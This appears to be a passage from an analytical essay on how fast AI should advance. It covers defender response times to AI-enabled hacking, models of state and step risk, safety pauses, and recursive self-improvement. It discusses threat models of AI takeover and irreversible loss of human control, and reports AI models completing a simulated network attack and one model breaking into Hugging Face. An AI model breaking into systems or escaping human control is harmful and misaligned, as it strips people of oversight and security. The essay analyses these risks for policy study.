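Growth during the response depends only on the ratio of the response time to the doubling time. At the fastest rate, one doubling every four months, cutting the response time from 12 months to six reduces the growth from eightfold to about 2.8-fold. Slowing progress to one doubling every eight months would have the same effect. If progress speeds up from one doubling every seven months to one every four, defenders who used to need 12 months can keep the growth at 3.3-fold by responding in just under seven. In theory, a faster defence can therefore replace slower progress, and people who worry about pace can choose whichever is easier.

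The same ratio gives the number of problems that defenders face at once. Suppose each doubling brings one new threat that takes 12 months to deal with. With a doubling every four months, defenders always have three responses under way. With one every seven months, they have fewer than two on average. Faster progress therefore adds to their workload even if each buffer stays as long as before, which makes Toner's worry about simultaneous threats more precise. A government with enough staff for two such projects would cope with a doubling every seven months but fall behind with one every four.

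Eightfold growth on a capability scale does not mean eight times as much harm. Many attacks work only when every step succeeds. In a 32-step attack, a model that improves from 16 steps to 31 nearly doubles its score but may still fail to reach its target, while one more step could give an attacker the whole network. Growth might also be harmless if existing protection has a wide margin. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability–control gap" as the capability of AI minus people's capacity to control it. The paper points out that neither quantity has an agreed scale and that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, though a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

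### The buffer in 2025 and 2026

The length of the buffer depends partly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their developers cannot withdraw them or prevent users from removing the safeguards. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated from its Capabilities Index that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In 2024, it had estimated the lag at about a year. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, gave a range of four to eight months. Epoch also estimated in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the world's best from six to 12 months earlier. Toner had thought such a transition often took a couple of years.

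A lag of three to eight months leaves people who need 12 months to respond exposed for four to nine months, unless they start before the capability first appears. The lag in hacking ability could be longer than these estimates, because they come mainly from general benchmarks, which developers of open models may train towards. It could also be shorter in practice, because many people can use the most advanced models over the internet before any open model catches up. The only protection against misuse by those people is the developer's work to refuse harmful requests and detect misuse.

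Cyber capability has meanwhile advanced quickly. The AI Security Institute tracks a time horizon like METR's, but for hacking tasks, and in late 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling about every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that the institute's February estimate had fallen to less than five months, and that two newer models had exceeded even that trend. If a response takes 12 months, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in that time when it doubles every eight months, and 5.3-fold when it doubles every five. The estimates for the newest models are probably the least certain here too.

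The institute also tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result is better evidence of danger to poorly defended organisations than to banks or intelligence agencies.

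### Exploits and patches

For software flaws, the times that matter are how long attackers take to exploit a flaw and how long defenders take to patch it. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), the security company Mandiant found that the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, reported that attackers had exploited about 29% of the flaws it added to its list in 2025 by the day they were publicly disclosed. Defenders are far slower. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median of 43 days for organisations to finish patching flaws that attackers are known to use, up from 32 a year earlier. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws.

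These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and attackers never exploit most published flaws. But when they do exploit one, the typical defender patches it more than a month after the attacks begin. Faster patching would not help much against attacks that begin before a patch exists. Those require other protection, such as dividing a network so that an intruder who breaks into one machine can't easily reach the rest.

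The rate of AI progress has little direct effect on this race. A capability that doubles every five months grows by only about 22% in 43 days. Organisations are losing because attackers can already write an exploit faster than organisations can install a patch, and organisations would keep losing if AI stopped improving tomorrow. At the other extreme, a hospital may replace a scanner only every ten years. In that time, a capability that doubles every five months would double 24 times. At half that rate, it would still double 12 times, growing about 4,000-fold. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, but both illustrate why the hospital needs protection that does not depend on keeping up with attackers, such as disconnecting the scanner from the internet.

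The pace of progress therefore seems most important for responses that take between several months and a few years, such as training staff, rewriting old software and changing purchasing rules. The post-quantum migration is among the slowest of these responses, and the danger in that case depends more on when someone breaks the old ciphers than on a gradual rise in capability.

### Does harm wait for adoption?

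The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main argument against worrying about the pace of AI. They think people should treat AI as a "normal" technology, meaning a powerful general-purpose one like electricity. *AI as Normal Technology* divides AI's path into four stages, each with its own speed limits: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. In their newsletter of the same name, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so there is less need to worry about how fast developers improve it. A new breakthrough would not change their minds, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities continue to advance rapidly.

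Adoption figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. They note that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users used these models on a given day before GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, and that the share then rose to 7%. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American businesses using AI recently rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. At that rate, the share would double in about 28 months, while some capability measures double in four or five.

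The ChatGPT example also shows that a developer can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption with one change to a product. The business survey counts a firm that occasionally drafts emails with AI the same as one that has reorganised all its work around AI, so the intensity of use may be growing much faster than the number of users. But some harms, such as mass unemployment, would depend on thousands of organisations changing how they work. For those harms, the figures are good evidence that faster invention will not bring equally fast harm.

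Hacking is different because an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* One person with a capable model can attack a hospital that has never bought any AI. The hospital's defences, however, depend on budgets, training and approval from busy staff. The slow adoption that protects workers from sudden upheaval therefore leaves potential victims exposed for longer. For misuse, the "normal technology" account is a reason to take response time more seriously.

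Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that defenders have coped with such a shift before. Programs called fuzzers bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks, and they have long found flaws on a scale people cannot match. Attackers could use fuzzers freely, but they became mainly a defensive tool because software makers had better access to their own systems and could run the fuzzers first. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition to a networked world was not painless, and that for a while 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

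This precedent is reassuring about finding flaws but less so about exploiting them. A fuzzer typically shows that a program crashes, and a skilled person still has to turn the crash into a working attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 study in which this step took about three weeks on average. Few people have the skill to do it, which limited the number of attacks. If AI can do their work, attacks could increase much faster than they did when fuzzers appeared, and smaller organisations that were not worth three weeks of an expert's time could become targets.

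### How far AI can speed up defence

AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws, and nobody has shown which side gains more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the possible changes significant and difficult to measure. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), the outcome depends partly on which tools people choose to develop and deploy. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's commentary predicts that attackers will gain in the short term and defenders in the long term. One reason to expect defenders to gain eventually is that software makers can search a program for flaws before releasing it and permanently fix the ones they find.

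Even if that is right about the long term, the short term may last as long as the slowest part of the response. Suppose a 12-month response takes four months to find flaws and write fixes, then eight months to install the fixes everywhere. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls only to 8.4 months. If attackers' capability doubles every four months, it still grows about 4.3-fold in that time. Halving the installation time without any help from AI would shorten the response slightly more, to eight months.

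Experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that this limit is real. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that more than 99% were not yet patched. This was partly because many of the reports were recent, but a person also had to check each one and release a fix. Mozilla had the staff to do this, and a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos. Firefox also updates itself, so most users received the fixes without doing anything.

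Organisations without security staff cannot respond like this. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those at real risk, and call early-access programmes for defenders, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, important but insufficient. Releasing a patch can also increase the risk to organisations that are late to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI speeds up that comparison. If software makers publish fixes faster but hospitals install them no faster, hospitals will have more publicly known flaws in their systems at any one time.

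## Whether a slower path carries less total risk

If protection takes time to build, slower progress gives people more time to build it. But it also keeps them at every dangerous stage for longer, so the total risk depends on which effect is larger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability, while step risk comes with each advance, however long the advance takes. Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" (cited in Damon Binder, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, 2021). Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk, because every year brings another chance of war. The first atomic test, in 1945, was a step, and some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If the bomb could have done so, taking ten more years to build it would have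 helped only if someone had discovered the problem in that time.

### Adding up the danger

The economist Li Gan turns the distinction into a formula. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures capability on a scale *F* that runs from 0 to 1. Let *h*(*F*) be the state hazard per month at level *F*, *t*′(*F*) the number of months spent per unit of capability at that level, and *k*(*F*) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. On a path with no pauses and no safety research, the cumulative hazard is

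*H* = ∫ *h*(*F*) *t*′(*F*) d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The first term is the time spent at each level multiplied by the state hazard there. The second is the total step hazard, and speed does not appear in it. The probability of catastrophe by the end of the path is *P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month at every level and the steps add a total hazard of 0.20. A path that takes 18 months has a cumulative hazard of 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38, which gives a 32% probability of catastrophe. If the same path takes 36 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56, and the probability is 43%. Even an instant leap would carry an 18% risk, because the hazard from the steps is the same at any speed.

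Under these assumptions, slowing down increases the total risk if nobody does anything useful with the extra time. The transition itself remains just as dangerous, and a slower one leaves people exposed to any other ongoing dangers for longer.

### When the extra time buys protection

Gan then adds safety research, which builds up a stock of knowledge *S* that multiplies both kinds of hazard by e^(−*S*). Knowledge gained early keeps protecting people at every later level. In the example, let *K* be the total step hazard, *T* the length of the path in months and *σ* the knowledge gained per month. If capability rises at a steady pace, the cumulative hazard becomes

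*H* = (*h* + *K*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*σT*))/*σ*.

The result depends heavily on how productive the research is:

| Share of remaining hazard that research removes each month | Risk on the 18-month path | Risk on the 36-month path |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 43% |
| 2% | 27% | 33% |
| 5% | 22.0% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 13% |

Doubling the length of the path lowers the risk only if the rate is above about 5.6% a month. At lower rates it raises the risk, even though the research is doing some good.

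The mix of state and step risk also matters. If all the danger came from steps, any useful research would make the slower path safer, because people would know more by the time they took each step. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) derives the opposite result for a constant state hazard: if all the danger came from that, the slower path would be more dangerous however good the research was. Knowledge grows at the same rate per month on both paths, so slowing down only adds months of exposure at the end. People who agree about how dangerous AI is and how productive safety research is can therefore still disagree about slowing down, depending on whether they think the danger comes from running AI systems or from building stronger ones.

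The risk depends on how a developer spends the extra months as well as how many there are. In the 5% row, slowing down evenly doesn't lower the risk. If the developer instead pauses for 18 months at the start to do safety research, then covers the path in the usual 18 months, it still finishes in month 36. But the risk is 19% instead of 22.5%, because much more of the learning comes before the first dangerous step.

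Gan gives a test for such a pause, assuming that the developer afterwards follows the same path it would have taken without the pause. Let *A* be the cumulative hazard still ahead, *m* the knowledge that a month of research adds, and *w* the state hazard per month of standing still. A pause lowers the risk if *mA* is greater than *w*. In the example, a pause at the start lowers the risk if research removes more than about 3.5% of the remaining hazard each month. The test is harder to pass later, because there is less hazard ahead for new knowledge to reduce. If stronger systems are also more dangerous to run, each month of standing still also adds more hazard.

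### What Gan's scenario assumes and finds

Gan fits the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost every intellectual task. The group judges that at full speed this would take 18 months and carry a 75% probability of catastrophe, which Gan interprets as an irreversible loss of human control. Gan also assumes that half of the hazard is state risk and half is step risk, and that three quarters of the total hazard comes after capability passes the halfway mark, in roughly the last three months.

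In the policy that Gan studies most closely, the developer spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research, while capability stays constant, before resuming normal development. Its stock of computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It puts the rest into more safety research.

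The policy must keep the hazard at or below about 4.9% a month without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months, in case a rival catches up. Gan finds that the policy meets both limits as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%.

Comparing this 8% with the 75% at full speed is slightly misleading, because the two figures assume different productivities for safety research. If the research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the policy reduces the risk from 75% to 2%. If it is only 69% as productive, the policy reduces the risk from more than 75% to 8%.

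On the slower path, customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. A milder version, with seven and a half months of safety research and some service during development, loses 4.1% of the five-year value but about half of the value over the first two years. It leaves an 8% risk and works only if the research is as productive as assumed.

The inputs to these calculations are judgments, not measurements. The most important is how much safety research reduces later hazard, which Gan says nobody has measured. Gan estimates it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that the risk would fall from 75% to about 40% under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that each month of research would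 have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard for the pause to bring the risk down to 40%.

The model is not evidence that a safety-case regime would cut the risk to 40%, because Gan chose the productivity that produces that figure. The 8% and 2% results depend on the same productivity. Someone who thinks the group was too optimistic about the regime should also expect less from a year of safety research.

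The starting risk is also much higher than many other estimates. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the hazard at full speed is lower but research removes the same share of it, the policy's benefit shrinks in proportion. The policy would cut a 10% risk to about 0.2%, a reduction of roughly 10 percentage points instead of 73, and customers would lose just as much service.

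Gan's results on weak research are probably more useful than the headline figures, because they show how a slowdown meant to reduce risk can increase it. If safety research achieves nothing, rules that reserve fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety raise the risk by about five points, since they slow development without protecting anyone. Under the same assumption, making developers do their research with older AI models raises it by 17 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

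Even a cap on the monthly hazard can raise the total risk. Suppose research is a quarter as productive as assumed and the risk at full speed is still 75%. The developer then has to go so slowly to stay under the cap that it finishes more than four years late. The total risk rises by 20 points because a small hazard that lasts for years can add up to more than a large one that lasts a few weeks.

Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, even 30 months are not enough, and no plan can keep both promises.

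One simplification in Gan's model strengthens the case for delay, and another weakens it. Gan assumes that early safety knowledge works fully on later systems. If half of it stops working by the end of the takeoff period, the year-first policy no longer fulfils both promises, even at the assumed productivity. Gan also counts danger only until that period ends. If the danger continues afterwards, knowledge gained earlier protects people for longer, which makes delay more valuable.

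### Growth in a world that is already dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar accounting to technology as a whole. Their slides start from the claim that technology has raised the risk of human extinction, putting humanity in a "time of perils" that will end in either safety or disaster. They respond to the common conclusion that progress should slow down by pointing out that standing still is safe only if no dangerous technology exists yet; a world that stopped in 1960, for example, would have kept its nuclear weapons.

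They give two reasons why faster progress can lower the total risk. First, people spend less time at each dangerous level. Second, richer societies will sacrifice more for safety, so risk may first rise with wealth and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. In the paper's December 2025 version, the growth rate that minimises the total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

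Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year at today's level of technology, 0.3% at the next level, and zero at the third. If each of the first two levels lasts a century, the total probability of catastrophe is 33%. If each lasts fifty years, it is 18%. But over the first hundred years, the risk is 18% in the faster world and only 10% in the slower one, because only the faster world goes through the more dangerous second level in that time. Goff (2025) similarly summarises the 2024 version as finding that acceleration generally lowers the long-term risk but may raise it in the short term. People who care mainly about the next few decades could reasonably prefer the slower path.

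The paper's weakest premise, when applied to AI, is that the acceleration is "sector-neutral", meaning it speeds up dangerous and protective technologies alike. The argument therefore gives little reason to oppose slowing AI while research on vaccines and computer security continues as usual. The second mechanism also needs someone who can turn wealth into safety for everybody. A rich country may be willing to spend heavily on safety but unable to stop a company abroad from taking risks. And the example above works only because the third level is safe. If every new level brought a new danger, hurrying through the first two would achieve much less.

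### The overhang objection

A developer in a hurry may test each system less, which would make the same step riskier when it happens quickly. The assumption so far, that each step is equally dangerous at any speed, may therefore be wrong.

Suppose, in the earlier example without safety research, that doubling the speed doubles the danger of every step. The steps' dangers then add up to 0.40 over nine months, 0.20 over 18 months (as before) and 0.10 over 36 months. The total risk is 39% on the nine-month path, 32% on the 18-month path and 37% on the 36-month path. It is lowest at about 19 months and rises if progress is either faster or slower. More generally, according to a passage of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate of growth can be finite if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero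 as long as there is any state risk.

Critics of pausing AI development argue that chips and ideas would pile up while developers waited, making progress faster and more dangerous when it resumed. A stock of unused resources that allows this kind of sudden catch-up is called an overhang. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project itself warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

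Catch-up can undo much of a delay. In Gan's scenario, a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start and then returns to its usual habits finishes only 5.2 months late. Slowing down has the same problem, since Gan calculates in the paper on racing companies that halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research stretches the 18 months only to about 22.

Whether the catch-up is harmful depends on how step hazard is assumed to vary with speed. If step hazard is only proportional to speed, the catch-up can lower the risk. In Gan's scenario, an early 12-month pause lowers the risk by almost five points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the developer then moves quickly through the later levels, where state hazard is high. A similar pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer spends it with a much more dangerous system.

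If hurried steps are more dangerous, the result can reverse. In the version of the example where doubling the speed doubles the danger of each step, a developer that waits 12 months and then sprints through the whole path in nine has a 46% risk of catastrophe. A developer that moves steadily and finishes in the same month has a 32% risk. The whole difference comes from the sprint, since both developers have the same average speed.

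The overhang is therefore more an objection to how a pause ends than to pausing itself. Gan's year-first policy avoids the sprint because the developer returns to its original pace and spends the extra computing power on safety. But someone has to enforce that pace after the pause, when a sprint has become cheap and tempting. Stopping the purchase of new chips would also shrink the overhang, though researchers' new ideas could still add to it.

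A growing stock of chips also makes an agreement between rivals harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After a two-year mutual pause, it would need less than six months. Each side would therefore have less time to respond if the other secretly started again. These figures rest on the same judgments as the rest of Gan's work, but the catch-up time would shrink as long as computing power kept growing while capability stood still.

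### Waiting in order to learn

Extra time can also help without any safety research, if people learn in the meantime whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose a new technology can't be withdrawn once it is released. Over the next ten years, it has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 a year and a 20% chance of causing harm of 3 a year. Releasing it now is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. If people would learn within a year whether it is harmful, waiting that year is worth 7.2 on average, because they would get nine years of benefit in the good case and would not release it in the bad one. If they would learn nothing, waiting is worth only 1.8, so immediate release is slightly better.

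Sometimes people can learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. If a year's trial at a tenth of full scale would reveal this, the trial is worth about 6.7, even though a version that proves harmful can never be withdrawn. A good policy may therefore be to start with a small trial rather than wait or go ahead at full scale.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this problem for a regulator and a company. The company decides how far to scale up a technology at each date and cannot scale it back down. It learns at least as much as the regulator about whether the technology is dangerous, but it cares less about the harms than the public does, or benefits more from success. The regulator does not know exactly what the company is learning or how far its interests differ from the public's.

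Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives the regulator a better worst-case outcome than an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on scale at each date that the regulator revises as information comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator loses nothing by using the cap. If the company knows more and wants to go slower than the cap allows, it has probably seen a reason for caution. Because the company is keener than the public to go ahead, the public should welcome the slower pace.

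They also prove that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the cap is the only rule of this kind that the regulator would never want to abandon halfway. A tax might offer an equally good guarantee at the outset, but the regulator could later see a way to improve on it, and a company that expected this might change its behaviour to influence the new rule.

This does not prove that slower is safer. If people learn nothing from waiting or from a trial, and the technology looks good on average, the best cap allows full scale at once. The theorem establishes what form a limit should take, but how tight it should be depends on how much people expect to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the same result holds if the extra time also lets people reduce the harm, for example through the kind of protection that Gan studies.

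The premise that there is only one company is the weakest when applied to AI. If a second company or another country would release the same technology anyway, a cap on the first company leaves much less time for learning. The regulator must also be able to see how far the company has scaled up and stop it at the cap. This is easier to imagine for a cap on the number of users than for one on research inside a laboratory.

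### What delay costs everyone else

Delay also prolongs dangers unrelated to AI that AI might reduce. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, mostly from things that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cure. It might also help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

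In his simplest model, he considers only the life expectancy of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence doesn't kill them and ends ageing, he assumes they would have about 1,400. Launching it therefore raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

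This calculation only compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait for AI to become safer, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, and is short when safety improves either very fast or very slowly. In 2021, Binder worked out a similar rule, which is to wait until the percentage growth rate of the chance of success is no higher than the rate at which background dangers strike.

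In one version of the model, the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by half each year, the best time to launch is after about four years, when little risk remains. If it falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years. If it falls by only 2% a year, the best time to launch is immediately, because people are dying faster than the technology is getting safer.

These waits assume that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives them 40 years left on average. The current rate is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are still far from old age. The assumption therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If the death rate stayed at 0.8%, the best wait in the 10% case would be about 20 years instead of nine. The best wait is probably between those two figures, since the people alive today will die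 at a higher rate as they age.

The weakest premise is Bostrom's moral choice to leave out everyone who might be born in the future, whose lives human extinction would prevent. He notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be best if those lives count. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and wrote that other important factors would bear on which timeline was best overall. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In Bostrom's model, older people would normally be more impatient because they have less to lose, so even the people it is supposed to favour may not want to rush.

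In Bostrom's models, the best strategy for many inputs is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, whereas in Gan's basic scenario it is better to pause at the start. The difference comes mostly from when safety research works best. A late pause is more useful if researchers can learn much more from advanced systems than from early ones. Gan tests a case in which research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge no longer applies. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves to month nine, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only three points more than pausing at the start. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

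A year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths, assuming AI would have prevented every death from its first day. Counting only people alive now, the delay saves more lives than that if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. With a 5% starting risk and research as productive as Gan assumes, a year of safety research at the start cuts the risk by about three points, which is more than enough. If research removes only 1% of the hazard each month, the year cuts the risk by 0.6 points, and the delay loses more of today's lives than it saves.

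## AI that speeds up AI research

The calculations about slower and faster paths assume that developers choose the pace of progress, or that money and chips determine it. AI may be a special case, because AI systems can do some of the research that produces better AI systems. A better model does more research, which yields a still better model sooner. By contrast, a faster Fourier transform does little to help researchers find an even faster one.

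In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't follow. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, progress will keep slowing even if machines do all the research.

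If AI is dangerous because it can speed up AI research, the field's speed so far is not the source of the danger. A field that had progressed slowly for forty years could also accelerate sharply once its products could do its research. A short doubling time today may bring that point closer, but it is little help in predicting what happens afterwards.

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds "We are not there yet". In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill write that others use it for any feedback from AI to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and instead ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing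 power stopped growing.

### When the loop accelerates

The loop accelerates only if each gain raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson gave an example. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and together they double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can now run two such researchers. The two would finish the next doubling in two months if it took four papers, but in four months if it took eight. Progress speeds up only if the next doubling takes fewer than six papers, twice the original number.

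The table continues both cases at the same ratios. In the last column, the work also grows by a third each time, but a third of the time for each original paper is spent on an experiment. Extra AI researchers can't shorten the experiment, and there are only enough chips to run one experiment at a time.

| Doubling | Months if the work grows by a third each time | Months if it grows 2.7-fold | Months if it grows by a third and experiments take a fixed time |
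|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Third | 1.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 0.6 | 9.5 | 3.6 |

In the first case, the doublings come so quickly that infinitely many would fit into nine months. That is impossible, so something outside the example must eventually stop it. Here, fixed experiments are enough to stop it, and progress speeds up a little before slowing down.

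Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally. Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient. Let *a* be the percentage by which this changes the rate of further improvement directly, because there are more ideas to build on but fewer easy ones left. Let *b* be the percentage by which it raises the capability of AI models, and *c* the percentage by which each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if

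*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

When *a* + *b* × *c* equals exactly 1, making algorithms 1% better also makes their monthly improvement 1% larger, so their percentage growth stays the same. In traditional industries, *a* alone is well below 1. If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and percentage growth gradually slows. Raising *c* to 0.7 brings the total to 1.06, and percentage growth speeds up. A modest improvement in how useful AI is to researchers could therefore bring the total above 1 without any visible break in the trend.

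Measurements have been close to the threshold, on both sides. Davidson cited an Epoch AI analysis of programs that classify ImageNet pictures, in which the second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. That would be just enough for progress to accelerate if AI did the research. He called the data very noisy, and improving image classifiers may not resemble developing general-purpose AI.

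Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly fourfold increase needed. They describe the calibration as tentative and say the figure has been rising.

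### What could hold it back

Davidson thought the best objection was that AI research needs large experiments, which take weeks no matter how many researchers there are. He didn't consider it decisive, because abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, or learn more from small versions. OpenAI had already predicted the performance of a large model from experiments that used a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

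He gave a similar answer to the objection that training a new model takes months. If better software had made training 10,000 times as efficient, a developer could train for one month instead of three and give up only a factor of three of that gain. Both answers assume that the AI systems doing the research would be good at deciding which experiments matter. If they weren't, a shortage of experienced people could slow the feedback loop instead.

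Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will make progress look closer to a straight line, partly because agents working on the same problem increasingly repeat each other. Published experiments haven't ruled this out. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a review of those experiments, found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. None of the studies established that improvement reliably accelerates. But academic experiments use far less computing power than the leading companies do, so they are weak evidence about what happens inside those companies.

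The loop could also accelerate without changing much outside the laboratory, if models became much better at AI research but only slightly better at everything else. That would delay many economic effects but offer less protection against hacking, which relies on many of the same programming skills as AI research.

### Why a fast takeoff would be worse

A warning shot is a failure or demonstration serious enough to show people a danger while they can still do something about it. A fast takeoff would leave fewer warning shots before the most dangerous systems exist and, as Joe Carlsmith pointed out, less time to act on them. Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, a system that people cannot control would arrive two years after the first serious warning. People would have less than 13 months to respond if progress became 1.9 times as fast, and about ten weeks if it became ten times as fast,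 a possibility that Davidson took seriously.

Testing suffers in the same way. If testing a model properly takes three months and progress is ten times faster than before, then by the time the results come in, the developer's newest system is ahead of the tested model by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Davidson adds that the acceleration might come just when models gain extremely dangerous abilities and the methods for controlling earlier models stop working. That would be worse than acceleration at a harmless stage.

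A fast takeoff also makes a small lead much larger. If progress is ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence that if a six-month lead in AI gave a country a lead of centuries in weapons technology, that country could probably impose its will on everyone else. The lead would be much smaller if AI first had to automate mines, factories and laboratories. Outsiders could also see that automation happening, whereas progress in software is hard to observe, as Davidson points out. A developer that can't tell how fast its rivals are moving may be less willing to stop for safety.

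More time doesn't guarantee that people will agree on what a warning means. Two months after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all leading laboratories to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

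### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, researchers who both worried about AI, debated whether takeoff would be sudden. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly less than one more to split on average, but grows exponentially if it causes slightly more than one. A small improvement in AI could similarly push the loop of AI improving AI past its threshold. He also thought a small group might find an approach everyone else had missed, as the Wright brothers did.

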